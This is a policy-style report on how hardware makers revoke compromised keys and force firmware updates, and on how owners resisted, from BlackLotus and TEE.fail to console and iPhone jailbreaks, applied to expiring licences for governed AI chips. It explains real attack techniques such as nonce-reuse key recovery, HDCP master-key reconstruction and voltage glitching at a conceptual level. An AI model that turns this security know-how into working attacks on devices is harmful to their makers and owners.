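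NSA's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) warned that the revocation list could not hold all the flawed boot loaders, so the malware's developers could switch to an unlisted one. The guide gave fingerprints for eight of the boot loaders but recommended other measures. Revoking them could also make old Windows installation discs and recovery drives unusable.

Microsoft eventually chose to revoke the certificate behind all of its earlier Windows boot loaders. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) sets out four steps:

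1. Add a new certificate, issued in 2023, to the allowed list.
2. Install a boot loader signed under the new certificate.
3. Add the old certificate, issued in 2011, to the forbidden list.
4. Store a minimum version number in the firmware.

A machine that took the third step before the second would reject its only boot loader, so Microsoft designed the controls to prevent this. The fourth step is an anti-rollback check that the new boot loaders perform on themselves to protect against future flaws. Older boot loaders don't perform this check, so Microsoft also has to revoke their certificate.

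| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Microsoft fixes the flaw |
| Late 2022 | Sellers advertise BlackLotus on crime forums |
| 1 March 2023 | ESET publishes its analysis |
| 9 May 2023 | Microsoft releases the first revocations, which owners have to turn on by hand |
| 11 July 2023 | Microsoft simplifies the steps |
| 9 April 2024 | Microsoft moves from listing boot loaders to revoking the certificate |
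| 9 July 2024 | Microsoft asks customers to start applying the revocation and adds the version number |
| 19 October 2026 | The 2011 certificate expires |

A final phase, in which Windows updates would revoke the certificate on every capable machine with no way to opt out, has not begun. Ogbuanya (2024), writing for Microsoft, announced the certificate revocation in April of that year, but by June an editor's note described the enforcement timetable as "under evaluation". Microsoft later ruled out starting before January 2026 and promised at least six months' notice. Its instructions, revised in June 2026, still gave no date, so the revocation remained optional more than four years after the fix.

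Microsoft has good reasons to hesitate, because it relies on each PC's firmware to change the lists correctly, and some firmware fails. Some VMware virtual machines would not start after the change, and Microsoft blocked it on PCs with certain Qualcomm firmware. In its guidance for businesses, Microsoft (2025) said that it could not test every combination of hardware and firmware, and that it did not intend to apply the measures for them, to avoid disruption. In March 2026, a Microsoft employee also told an administrator that many businesses start machines from recovery drives or over the network, and that each of those sources needs a new boot loader first (Microsoft, 2026).

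Attackers exploited the delay. Kaspersky's *New BlackX UEFI bootkit exploiting Baton Drop* (October 2026) described malware that closely resembles BlackLotus and uses the same flaw. Attackers had used it early that year against diplomatic organisations in Tajikistan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan. Kaspersky suspects APT41, a hacking group linked to China. According to The Hacker News' *BlackX UEFI Bootkit Bypasses Secure Boot on Patched Windows Systems Missing Revocations* (2026), the attackers took advantage of organisations that had installed the patches but not carried out the manual revocation. Kaspersky's researchers thought the attackers had probably counted on few organisations knowing that this step was necessary.

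The certificate's expiry did not help, because Secure Boot ignores expiry dates when it checks a boot loader. The old boot loaders will keep starting until someone adds the certificate to the forbidden list. But expiry can prevent defenders from blocking them. Notebookcheck reports that PCs without Microsoft's newer certificates will still start normally but can no longer receive new revocation lists.

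The victims of BlackLotus and BlackX would have wanted the revocation. On many PCs, an owner who doesn't want it can avoid it by turning off Secure Boot or restoring the factory lists from a settings menu. Microsoft's recovery instructions use both methods. These options are sensible for a home computer that won't start, but a governed AI chip could not offer either.

NSA's guide also shows how a revocation can be enforced even when the machine itself doesn't enforce it. Many PCs have a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that records which programs ran at start-up. The chip can't stop BlackLotus, but a company's network can read its records and block an infected machine from protected files.

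### TEE.fail and Intel's updated lists

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on servers that use DDR5, the newest common type of memory. They put a device between the processor and the memory and recorded the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the researchers built the device from off-the-shelf parts for under $1,000.

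The design relied on encrypted memory being useless to someone watching the wires. But the encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value, and the researchers used these repetitions to extract secret keys from software protected by Intel's TDX and the newest version of AMD's SEV-SNP, including attestation keys on Intel machines. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running work on a graphics processor without its protection.

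AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel likewise considers this kind of attack outside the scope of its memory encryption. With no firmware fix coming, revocation was the main response.

As a demonstration, the researchers had set up a bot that produced false reports signed with a genuine SGX key. Intel revoked the key's certificate and asked verifiers to download a list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November, twelve days after AMD's bulletin. Verifiers that use the new list reject the bot's reports.

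A verifier that keeps using an older copy of the revocation list still accepts revoked keys. The researchers had distributed a sample verification tool with the bot, and Intel warned that the tool would keep accepting the false reports because it contained a saved copy of the earlier list. Anyone who tested the revocation with that tool would have wrongly concluded that the revocation had failed.

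The new list also left the flaw in place. The same equipment can extract a key from another server, and Intel can revoke that key only after learning that someone has misused it. The bot's misuse was easy to detect because its reports were public and showed which certificate they used. A cloud company that had taken a key from one of its own machines would have no reason to disclose it. Intel asked people to notify it if they suspect misuse of a key, but a customer would see nothing unusual in a single false report.

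A verifier that compares reports may notice that something is wrong if a single key signs for hundreds of supposedly separate servers. A regulator collecting reports from a whole fleet of AI chips could make this comparison, but a customer who sees only its own few reports can't. To avoid detection, an owner would need a different key for each chip it was pretending to have, and would have to open a server to get each one.

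### Android's shared keys

Revoking the bot's key affected one machine, which belonged to the people who had broken it. Revoking an Android phone's key can affect many owners, because phones in the same batch share one. Banking and other apps can ask a phone to attest that its hardware and software are genuine. Google (2019) explained that manufacturers of phones with Android 8.0 or later had to install a batch attestation key from Google on each phone at the factory. Sharing the key protects privacy because an attestation doesn't identify a particular phone.

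It also means that someone who extracts the key from one phone can sign as any phone in the batch. People have leaked and traded keyboxes, the files that contain such keys. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes*, part of the documentation for an attestation-checking program, explains that a device using a leaked keybox can produce reports that look valid until the key is revoked.

Google revokes a key if someone discloses it by accident, mishandles it, or appears to have extracted it. At first, each key's certificate contained the address of a conventional revocation list. Google found that neither these lists nor the usual alternative, a server that reports the status of one certificate at a time, was flexible enough, so it began publishing its own status list. The bank's server, not the phone, has to enforce this list by downloading it and looking up the key. A server that checks only the signatures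 will go on accepting a leaked key.

Once a server does check, every phone in the batch fails, including those whose owners did nothing wrong. Owners couldn't fix the problem themselves and, according to XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*, needed the manufacturer to repair the phone. This gives Google a reason to put off revoking a key it only suspects is compromised, and the delay helps an attacker.

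In Android 12, Google began replacing factory-installed keys with a new system, Remote Key Provisioning, which became mandatory in Android 13. The phone now holds its own private key, and the factory records only the public half. When an app needs attestation, the phone uses a short-lived certificate requested from Google over the internet. If a flaw exposes the keys in use, the phone can get new ones after the flaw is fixed, so its owner does not permanently lose access. Manufacturers also no longer handle secret keys that an employee could leak, as Venafi notes in an account of Google's announcement.

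Short-lived certificates reduce the dependence on lists. A leaked batch key works until someone reports it and the bank's server has the new list. With the newer system, Google can decline to renew a compromised phone's certificate, and the phone will fail attestation when the old one expires, even at a bank that never downloads a list. If certificates lasted a hypothetical 30 days, a thief would have at most 30 days after Google stopped issuing them. A phone kept offline to avoid the refusal also loses the ability to attest once its certificate expires.

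The newer system also requires verifiers to recognise a new root certificate. Google replaced the old one, which sat at the top of the chain that every bank's server uses to check a phone's report, as part of the change. *Android Key Attestation Root Certificate Rotation (2026)* warns that a server that recognises only the old root rejects most modern phones. A bank that hasn't updated its software therefore locks out honest owners, although nobody has revoked anything.

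The change does not help phones that still rely on a factory-installed batch key. Google also has to know which phones to refuse. If a class break let attackers extract the permanent private keys of newer phones, they could request certificates in those phones' names, and Google would keep issuing them until it noticed.

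## What happened when owners fought the updates

Unlike the victims of BlackLotus, many owners of disc players, games consoles and graphics cards did not want a repair, because the protection restricted the owners themselves. They also had forums for sharing what they found. Their behaviour is the closest available guide to what the owner of a restricted AI chip might do.

### Disc players and the race to replace keys

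AACS, the video disc standard that uses subset difference encryption, first appeared on discs in April 2006 and protected both Blu-ray and its rival format, HD DVD. Its weak point was software players on PCs, because a program that decrypts a film has to keep the key in memory for a while, and the computer's owner can read that memory.

In December 2006, a hobbyist known as muslix64 began extracting keys for individual films. By 13 February 2007, another hobbyist, Arnezami, had found a key that opened every AACS disc published until then. In *More AACS Cracking*, Schneier thought the important question was how well HD DVD and Blu-ray would recover, since their designers had expected such attacks.

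On 16 April the AACS licensing body announced that it had revoked the keys of two software players, PowerDVD and WinDVD. Their users had to install a patch with new keys to play new discs. The first of these discs were due in shops on 22 May, about three months after a player's key had leaked. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) attributes part of the delay to the licence agreement, which gave player makers ninety days' notice before the body could revoke their keys. Customers who got the discs early confirmed that the leaked keys no longer worked.

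On 17 May, five days before the release date, SlySoft, a company in Antigua, updated its copying program to handle the new discs. It had apparently taken a key from a different player and kept it secret until the licensing body had blacklisted all the others. The body could identify the player SlySoft had broken, but the ninety days would then start again. Princeton CITP pointed out that attackers could collect several keys and release them one at a time. Four spare keys, each good for ninety days, would keep new discs copyable for about a year.

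Later key sets had mixed results:

| Key set | First discs | First known break | Days of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 April 2006 | 13 February 2007 | 301 |
| 3 | 22 May 2007 | 17 May 2007 | 0 |
| 7 | 6 April 2008 | 11 April 2008 | 5 |
| 8 | 26 August 2008 | 26 August 2008 | 0 |
| 9 | About 3 September 2008 | 20 March 2009 | About 198 |
| 12 | 9 October 2008 | 6 April 2009 | 179 |

The longer intervals may make the system look more effective than it was, because they are based on the dates when breaks became public, and a company that sells copying software has good reason to keep its keys secret. The licensing body kept issuing new sets, reaching at least number 78 by August 2022, but none of them protected discs that people already owned.

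BD+, the commercial version of the plan by Kocher and colleagues to put security code on the disc, was meant to do better. Some studios chose Blu-ray over HD DVD because of it, and one industry analyst expected it to last ten years. The first BD+ discs came out in October 2007, and by March 2008 SlySoft was selling a program that copied them.

The studios could answer with new code on the next disc, without waiting for player makers. In late 2008, SlySoft said it would need until early the following year to defeat a new version of the BD+ code, then defeated it before the end of December. Each new version made copiers do fresh work, as BD+'s designers had promised. But the code ran on a simple interpreter that attackers could imitate on a PC, and once one company had built a good imitation, all its customers could use it. A delay of a few weeks still helped a studio somewhat, since a film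 sells best when it is new.

### HDCP and its master key

In HDCP, each device has a public number and a secret one. Without contacting anyone else, a player and a screen can use these numbers to agree on a key for encrypting the video sent between them.

Suppose the licensing company keeps a secret table with two rows, (3, 5) and (5, 2). A device's public number is a pair of zeros and ones that selects rows, and its secret is the sum of the selected rows.

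- A player with the public pair (1, 0) gets the first row, so its secret is (3, 5).
- A screen with the public pair (1, 1) gets both rows added together, so its secret is (8, 7).

Each device then uses the other's public pair to choose which of its own secret numbers to add. The player adds 3 and 5 to get 8. The screen uses only its first number, which is also 8. The results always match because the table is symmetric, with the same number in row 1, column 2 as in row 2, column 1.

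The scheme is weak because the secrets are simple sums. Anyone who extracts both can subtract (3, 5) from (8, 7) to get the missing row, (5, 2), which completes the table. The real table has 40 rows of 40 numbers, so the secrets of about 40 suitable devices are enough to recover it. Cryptographers pointed this out in 2001, when few people owned an HDCP device.

In September 2010, someone anonymously published the full table, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed that it worked. This made HDCP's revocation list useless. A valid public number has 40 binary digits, 20 of them ones, so there are about 138 billion valid numbers. Anyone with the table can compute the secret for any of them. If the licensing company revokes one number, the attacker can switch to another, and revoking them all would disconnect every HDCP screen.

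The industry responded with HDCP 2, a new design with different cryptography, and studios came to require it for 4K video. This protects new content by requiring new hardware, because a television that supports only the first version can't show that video, whatever its owner installs.

### Consoles whose firmware could change

Microsoft's Xbox 360 had anti-rollback fuses. At the end of October 2006, Microsoft released firmware with a flaw in the hypervisor, the layer that kept games from running unsigned code. The people who found the flaw gave Microsoft the full details on 3 January 2007. They waited until 28 February to publish, after Microsoft had released a fix on 9 January.

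This repair was unusually quick, and owners had to install it to play online. But in August 2007 Arnezami, who had earlier broken AACS, published a way around the fuses. The console checked a 16-byte code that tied its start-up data to that particular machine. It compared the code one byte at a time and stopped at the first wrong byte, so a guess with a correct first byte took slightly longer to fail. An owner could therefore find the bytes one after another, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 tries instead of up to 2¹²⁸ for a blind search. The fuses still held the right value, but the designers had wrongly assumed that an attacker could learn nothing from a failed comparison except that it had failed.

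Microsoft corrected the comparison and closed another route of attack in August 2009. Two years later, hackers released an attack that sent the processor very short electrical reset signals as it checked its start-up code, making it accept altered code. Updates made this attack harder but did not stop it. Microsoft stopped producing the console in 2016, but interest in it has continued. *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* (Rob, 2026) describes a new break that gets past the hypervisor by exploiting delays in the mechanical hard drive.

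Sony's PlayStation 3 failed at the signature. The method Sony used to sign software needs a new random number, *k*, for every signature. Sony used the same one each time. If *x* is the private key, *h* the fingerprint of a file, and *r* and *s* the two published parts of its signature, then two signatures give:

*s*₁*k* = *h*₁ + *rx*

*s*₂*k* = *h*₂ + *rx*

Only *k* and *x* are secret. Subtracting one equation from the other removes *x* and gives *k*, which can then be put into either equation to find *x*. The real calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime, but the steps are the same. The group fail0verflow announced the mistake in December 2010, and within days the hacker George Hotz had published one of the console's most important keys.

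Sony released firmware in January 2011 with properly made keys for the parts that an update could change. In March it rearranged the start-up process to avoid depending on the exposed key. That repair lasted about 19 months, until keys for an even earlier stage leaked in October 2012. No update could replace those keys. Sony had changed the start-up code in newer models by then, but tens of millions of older consoles remained vulnerable to anyone who could get modified firmware onto them.

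### The PlayStation 5 in the autumn of 2026

Sony is now in the same contest over the PlayStation 5, of which it has shipped more than 100 million. On 31 December 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *PS5 Jailbreak Now Possible After ROM Keys Leak*, console hackers began discussing a leak of what appeared to be the boot ROM's keys. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* explains that the keys, if genuine, would let hackers decrypt and study the program that starts the console. Studying that program makes it easier to find flaws. The leak was less serious than the PlayStation 3 leak, to which Outlook Respawn compared it, because the PlayStation 3 keys let people sign replacement software and these do not.

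A jailbreak, which lets owners run unapproved software, followed in the autumn. Connor (2026) reported in *New PS5 jailbreak means almost every console can now be unlocked* that by 1 October 2026 one called Relapse supported every firmware version from 7.00 to 13.60. It is unclear whether the leaked keys helped. Sony then began releasing updates about every two weeks.

| Firmware | Released | What hackers reported |
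|---|---|---|
| 14.20 | 21 October | Partial break within hours |
| 14.22 | 2 November | Break by 16 November |
| 14.23 | 18 November | No working public jailbreak by 3 December |
| 14.40 | 3 December | Nothing yet |

These reports need some caution. *Sony Patches PS5 Again* (Harper, 2026) notes that the 14.20 break reached only the level at which games and apps run, and a full jailbreak also needs control of the operating system's core. *GTA 6 Update 1.002.001 Released as Latest PS5 Firmware Gets Cracked* (Co, 2026) called the 14.22 break "alleged". On 3 December, the available jailbreaks still reportedly worked only on older firmware, according to VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks* (2026). Sony may therefore have been staying slightly ahead of the jailbreakers.

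Sony's strongest incentive for updating was Grand Theft Auto VI, the most anticipated game in years, which came out on 19 November. *Sony says this PS5 update is mandatory* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Sony told owners they had to install the new firmware before they could play it. Owners hoping for a jailbreak had to choose between waiting on the old firmware and playing the game.

In late November, a hacker known as Jordy warned owners who wanted a jailbreak not to update past version 14.23, and to stay on 14.00 if they still had it. Jordy gave this advice even though Sony had paid the hacker $50,000 for reporting a flaw in September.

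AI is also letting more people attempt such work. In October 2026, hackers reportedly jailbroke Nintendo's Switch 2 with help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, though *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreak breakthrough shows what AI can do* (Mirchandani, 2026) stressed that it was far from a one-click hack. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) described amateurs with AI tools as undermining the idea of a locked-down console.

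### Flaws in the boot ROM

Nintendo's original Switch also has anti-rollback fuses. In April 2018, hackers published a flaw in the boot ROM of its Nvidia processor. The flaw let owners take control of the console before it counted its fuses, and skip the count. Nintendo had sold nearly 18 million Switches by the end of March.

The processor could store small corrections to its ROM in fuses, but only the factory could set them. Nintendo began selling corrected consoles around mid-2018 but could not fix earlier ones. By 2020, hackers were selling small circuit boards that bypassed the corrected consoles' security by disturbing their power supply. Someone had to buy a board and solder it into each console, whereas bypassing security on an old one took little more than a cable. The correction therefore restored some of the expense and work of breaking into each device, but only for new consoles.

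The best-known case on phones is checkm8, an exploit published on 27 September 2019. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, lists Apple's A5 to A11 processors as vulnerable, which covers the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. The exploit's author said it affected hundreds of millions of devices. Apple had already removed the flaw from its next processor, the A12, but was still selling the vulnerable iPhone 8. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) urged journalists, activists and politicians to buy a newer phone.

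The boot ROM in those newer phones had no public exploit until June 2026, when the research firm Paradigm Shift published usbliter8, which exploits a different flaw in the A12 and A13. SecurityWeek reported that it affects millions of iPhones. Every iPhone processor that Apple introduced from 2011 to 2019 now has a public break that no update can remove. Some phones with these processors are still in normal use, and TechSpot noted that the iPhone 11 would get at least another year of software updates.

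Both attacks need physical access. Security Affairs' *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices* explains that usbliter8 has not been shown to break the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the phone's passcode and encryption keys. That protection matters a great deal to someone whose phone is stolen, but much less when the attacker is the owner, who knows the passcode and only wants to run other software.

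The Xbox One lasted longest, from its release in 2013 until its first complete break became public in March 2026. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of how the researcher Markus Gaasedelen disturbed the processor's voltage twice in quick succession. The first made the boot ROM skip setting up its memory protection, and the second diverted it to Gaasedelen's code. Gaasedelen considers the flaw impossible to patch.

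The Xbox One had unusually good defences against physical attack, but hobbyists' weaker motive to break it probably also helped protect it. From 2016 Microsoft let owners run their own programs on an ordinary console, in a mode separate from commercial games. Hobbyists who only wanted to write software no longer had to defeat the console's security, so pirates had fewer skilled allies.

### Apple's signature for each installation

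Apple has the strongest control over downgrades of any company in this section, because its phones need permission for each installation. When an owner installs iOS, the process works like this:

1. The phone sends Apple's server its unique chip number, the fingerprints of the software it is about to install, and a fresh random number.
2. The server checks whether Apple still allows that version.
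3. If so, the server signs a reply covering all three items.
4. The phone checks the signature and installs the software only if everything matches.

Apple usually stops approving an old version within a few weeks of releasing a new one. From then on, no phone can install the old version through the normal process, even if its owner saved the file. Each approval contains the phone's chip number, so it doesn't work on another phone.

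When Apple introduced signing for individual phones in 2009, owners saved the server's replies and replayed them after Apple had withdrawn its approval. The random number, added in iOS 5 in 2011, normally prevented this.

Apple applies this control by changing a setting on its own server. Unlike a fuse, it doesn't require anything to reach the chip beforehand. The change takes effect at once for every phone that contacts the server, and Apple can reverse it later. But owners depend on Apple whenever they reinstall the software, and a long server outage would leave them unable to repair their phones.

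The control also applies only at installation. A phone that already has the flawed version can keep running it for years without further approval from Apple. The owner of a phone with a boot ROM flaw can run code that never checks for Apple's signature.

In July 2019, Apple released iOS 12.4, which accidentally brought back a flaw that an earlier version had fixed, so installing the update made a phone easier to break. In August, hackers used the flaw to publish the first jailbreak for an up-to-date iPhone in years. Apple fixed the flaw again eight days later, five weeks after releasing iOS 12.4.

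### Cutting consoles off

A console maker can also block modified consoles from its online services. In November 2009 Microsoft banned between 600,000 and a million Xbox 360s from its network, according to press estimates. The banned consoles still played games from discs, and many owners sold theirs to people who didn't play online.

Each Switch identifies itself to Nintendo's servers with its own certificate, so Nintendo could ban one modified console without affecting any other. The owner could get a banned console back online only by using a certificate taken from another Switch. The bans kept many cheaters and pirates off the network. Careful owners responded by keeping an unmodified console for online play and a modified one that never connected.

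A ban has no effect on a console kept offline. Satellite broadcasters had a much stronger position than film and game companies, which have to deliver their product only once. A pirate's smartcard was useless without the broadcaster's signal, and in January 2001 the US company DirecTV used that signal to disable pirated cards.

### Nvidia's limit on mining

Nvidia's attempt to restrict mining is the nearest precedent in hardware, because it limited what owners could compute on their graphics processors. In early 2021, people were buying graphics cards in bulk to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and gamers struggled to find them. Nvidia released the RTX 3060 on 25 February with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. The company said the driver, the chip and the card's firmware checked one another, so changing the driver alone would not remove the limit.

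In March, Nvidia published a test version of its driver that removed the mining limit in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, explaining that it contained code meant for internal development. But miners already had copies, and the cards accepted them because they carried Nvidia's genuine signature, so miners could get around the limit without finding a flaw.

Nvidia could not make existing cards reject the leaked driver, so it made RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May require a newer driver with an updated limiter. It also added a limiter to new versions of its faster cards, which it labeled "Lite Hash Rate". Neither change affected cards that miners already had.

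Developers of mining software got around the new limiter gradually. It identified mining by a program's behaviour, so they looked for behaviour that it would not detect. In August 2021, one popular program recovered about 70 per cent of the full mining speed. In May 2022, its developers released a version that recovered all of it. Four months later, Ethereum stopped using mining.

The limiter therefore cost miners some of their income for about a year, when it mattered most. That may have been enough for Nvidia, which only needed to make the cards less attractive to miners until the boom ended. Owners would likewise search for ways around any rule for AI chips that depends on recognising a forbidden workload, for as long as that workload remained valuable.

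### Comparing the cases

| Product and break | What the maker could renew | Time to the repair | How long the repair held | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AACS, 2007 | Player keys, for new discs | About 3 months | Broken 5 days before release | All earlier discs |
| BD+, 2008 | Security code on new discs | Next releases | Weeks or months | Discs already sold |
| HDCP, 2010 | Nothing | None | None | Every device with the first version |
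| Xbox 360, 2007 | Firmware, backed by fuses | 6 days | About 7 months | Consoles kept on the flawed version |
| PlayStation 3, 2010 | Most firmware keys | Under 3 months | About 19 months | Tens of millions of older consoles |
| Switch, 2018 | New consoles only | A few months | About 2 years | At least most of the first 18 million |
| iPhone (A5 to A11), 2019 | New models only | Already in 2018 models | Until June 2026 | Hundreds of millions of devices |
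| Xbox One, 2026 | Nothing by update, according to the finder | None | None | Consoles with the flawed boot ROM |
| PlayStation 5, 2026 | Firmware | Days or weeks | From hours to about two weeks, where hackers reported a break | Consoles whose owners don't update |
| Nvidia limiter, 2021 | New cards only | About 2 months | 3 months in part, a year in full | Cards sold before mid-May 2021 |

Owners installed updates they disliked when something they wanted came with them, such as a new film, a new game or access to online play. Even people with no interest in security did this. New games are a weaker incentive than they seem, because hackers can sometimes alter them to run on old firmware.

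Installing the updates also did not always stop the attack. Nearly everyone who wanted new films in 2007 had to patch their software player, but copying continued because one broken player could supply a film to everybody. Consoles and AI chips each have to be unlocked individually before they can run unapproved software, so every unit that takes an update helps the defender. Consoles are therefore a better guide to AI chips than discs are.

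The lasting failures had more technical causes. The Switch and iPhone flaws were in the ROM, which updates couldn't change. Every HDCP device depended on the same secret, so once it was exposed, legitimate devices could no longer be distinguished from attackers' devices. The PlayStation 3 had some of both problems.

The remaining cause was that the device stayed useful without further support from its maker. An offline Xbox 360 still played its discs, and a mining card with a working driver needed nothing more from Nvidia. The owner of such a device loses only future benefits by refusing an update, and can often avoid that loss by buying a second unit and updating only that one.

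## Can AI chips force a hostile owner to update?

An owner who keeps a console offline to avoid updates misses some new games. The maker of an AI chip could impose a far greater penalty by building a chip that stops working unless it gets the update. Nvidia's AI chips already have some of the parts needed for this, but none of the documents discussed here describes an Nvidia chip that stops working without an update.

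### What Nvidia documents about the H100

The H100, part of Nvidia's Hopper generation, is no longer the company's newest AI chip. But it was the first graphics processor with confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is using it, and outside researchers have examined it closely.

Nvidia has authenticated the firmware of its data-centre chips since the Volta generation. Turing and Ampere added encrypted firmware, firmware revocation and countermeasures against attacks that disturb a chip while it runs. Hopper added a root of trust on the chip and a record of the firmware that ran at start-up. Nvidia says the H100's protections cover software rollback attacks. The product description that Petrie quotes also mentions key revocation, so Nvidia can presumably retire a stolen signing key.

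*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the H100's start-up sequence from driver code, patents, talks and a developer forum. On boards with a separate security chip, both that chip and a boot ROM inside the H100 check the first piece of firmware. An owner who tampers with the separate chip's wires therefore still has to get past the ROM. The processor that runs this firmware then checks the firmware of a second internal processor, which checks the firmware of a third.

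Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns customers who use these protections that once they install Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later, Nvidia doesn't support downgrading to 1.7.1 or earlier. The document doesn't specify whether the hardware rejects the older firmware or Nvidia just won't help customers who install it.

For attestation, each H100 has its own private key in fuses. A customer's software requests a signed report from the chip. The report contains 64 measurements, such as fingerprints of the chip's firmware and settings. The software then downloads Nvidia's reference measurements for the reported firmware and driver versions and compares the two sets. According to Gu and colleagues, the chip derives the key that signs the report from measurements taken at start-up, which resembles DICE.

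The customer's software also checks with an Nvidia server whether any of the certificates has been revoked. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the server's response must contain a random number from the request, so nobody can reuse an old response. A site without a network connection can check reports locally, but Nvidia warns that the revocation data used there may be out of date.

An uncompromised chip can fail these checks. Nvidia repairs faulty memory on some Hopper chips by setting fuses that permanently switch off the bad channel, so the owner doesn't have to return the chip. The repair changes the chip's measurements. Drivers older than r550.127.05 did not recognise the new values, so repaired chips could fail attestation even though they were still secure. Nvidia told owners to upgrade the driver, which is a small inconvenience for a cloud customer. But if a chip had needed to pass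 attestation to keep running, routine maintenance could have shut it down.

### What the documents leave open

These sources don't explain where the H100 keeps its minimum firmware version, how many times that minimum can rise, or whether an update raises it automatically. Petrie wants regulators to check the stored minimum, but it isn't in Nvidia's list of attestation results, which does include the firmware and driver versions.

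Gu and colleagues also found that Nvidia's patents and a company talk give different accounts of which internal processor produces the attestation report. Nobody outside Nvidia seems to know how the third processor gets its firmware. The researchers then read every address in a 16 MB control area that the server can reach. With the protections on, 1,042 of about 4.2 million locations still returned data, and Nvidia has not publicly explained what they contain.

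A bigger problem with a hostile owner is that confidential computing is optional. Whoever runs the server can switch it off, and a company training its own model on its own data may have no reason to switch it on. Nvidia also leaves some physical attacks out of its threat model, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections to its memory, which carry unencrypted data. Gu and colleagues report that designers consider such attacks highly impractical. That may be right for a cloud data centre, but a hostile owner can practise on spare chips.

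### Why publishing an update is not enough

A laboratory that trains its own models offline can ignore a published fix. The maker could revoke the chips' certificates, but the laboratory has no customers who would reject the chips as a result.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider voluntary updates sufficient if the chips only have to prove to others how they have been used. The proof shows which version of the rules was in force, so the other side can reject a proof made under an old version. But voluntary updates fail when the chip itself has to enforce the new rules.

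Sending the chip a command to stop doesn't work either, since the owner controls every cable that leads to it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) concludes that the only reliable remote off-switch is a permission that expires. If the owner blocks all messages, the permission can't be renewed and the chip stops when it expires.

### Licences that expire and name a minimum version

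A usage licence is such a permission. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar commercial system, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock functions of their processors.

In Petrie's 2024 design, a licence is a small signed file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last nearly eight days at an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second. Petrie and Aarne add a minimum firmware version to the licence. They would also move the check from the AI chip's own firmware to a "guarantee processor", a small, simple processor that outsiders can audit, inside a case that resists tampering or shows signs of it.

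Together, the two proposals work like this:

1. The owner sends the licence issuer the chip's identity and receives a signed licence.
2. The chip checks the signature, its own identity, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
3. It compares its firmware version with the minimum in the licence. If its version is too low, it does no work until the owner installs newer firmware.
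4. It permanently records the licence as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Suppose version 8 fixes a flaw in version 7. The issuer then puts "minimum 8" in every new licence. An owner can keep using version 7 until the old licence runs out, and must then either update or lose the use of the chip. The chip has to repeat the version check each time it starts. Otherwise, an owner could activate a licence under version 8 and then restart with version 7.

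*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes putting the expiry date in the firmware instead. Each release would expire after about three months, or perhaps one month for early versions, which are more likely to contain flaws. The device would then lock until its owner installed a newer release or a signed extension.

Neither scheme can be forced onto chips that owners already have. In 2024, Petrie estimated that licensing could reach existing chips within a year through a firmware update, but a hostile owner would refuse that update like any other. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. On new chips, the maker can install the licensing firmware at the factory.

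The hardware versions are further from being ready. In April, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated on-chip metering as still requiring research and development, and cited an earlier assessment that found no working prototypes.

### Clocks, delivery and hoarding

A chip can measure how long a licence lasts in clock cycles or calendar time. Counting cycles is simpler, and Petrie suggests comparing several of the chip's internal clocks to detect tampering. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an owner could secretly leave a chip unused and save its licensed cycles for later. An owner who expects a useful attack to emerge could keep a set of chips on old firmware this way. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports to prevent this.

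With a real-time clock, the owner gains nothing by waiting, because the licence expires on a fixed date whether or not the chip has been used. But O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner might try to slow the clock by changing its temperature or interfering with its power supply. The clock also needs a battery, ideally inside the protected case, to keep time while the machine is off.

Delivery is the easy part, because a signed file is safe to send by any route. An owner could request licences by email and carry them into an isolated building on a storage device. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects licensing to work at sites with no network connection, with people relaying requests if necessary. Petrie and Aarne suggest a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. A secret facility could receive frequent licences this way without any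 risk of data leaving through the link.

This works only if the chip can record which licences it has used. One-way fuses can store that record, but they eventually run out. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes that the chip create a random number at every start and accept only a licence that contains it. That prevents reuse, but the number has to be sent to the issuer, so a one-way link into the site is no longer enough. Each restart also has to wait for the issuer's reply.

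Owners could also hoard licences, so security depends on how long an owner can run the chip on all the licences already in hand. Someone with twelve unused one-month licences, for example, can run old firmware for a year. Petrie would have the issuer ask for attested proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before granting more. If the chip has a real-time clock, each licence can also carry an activation deadline.

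### The race between the attack and the repair

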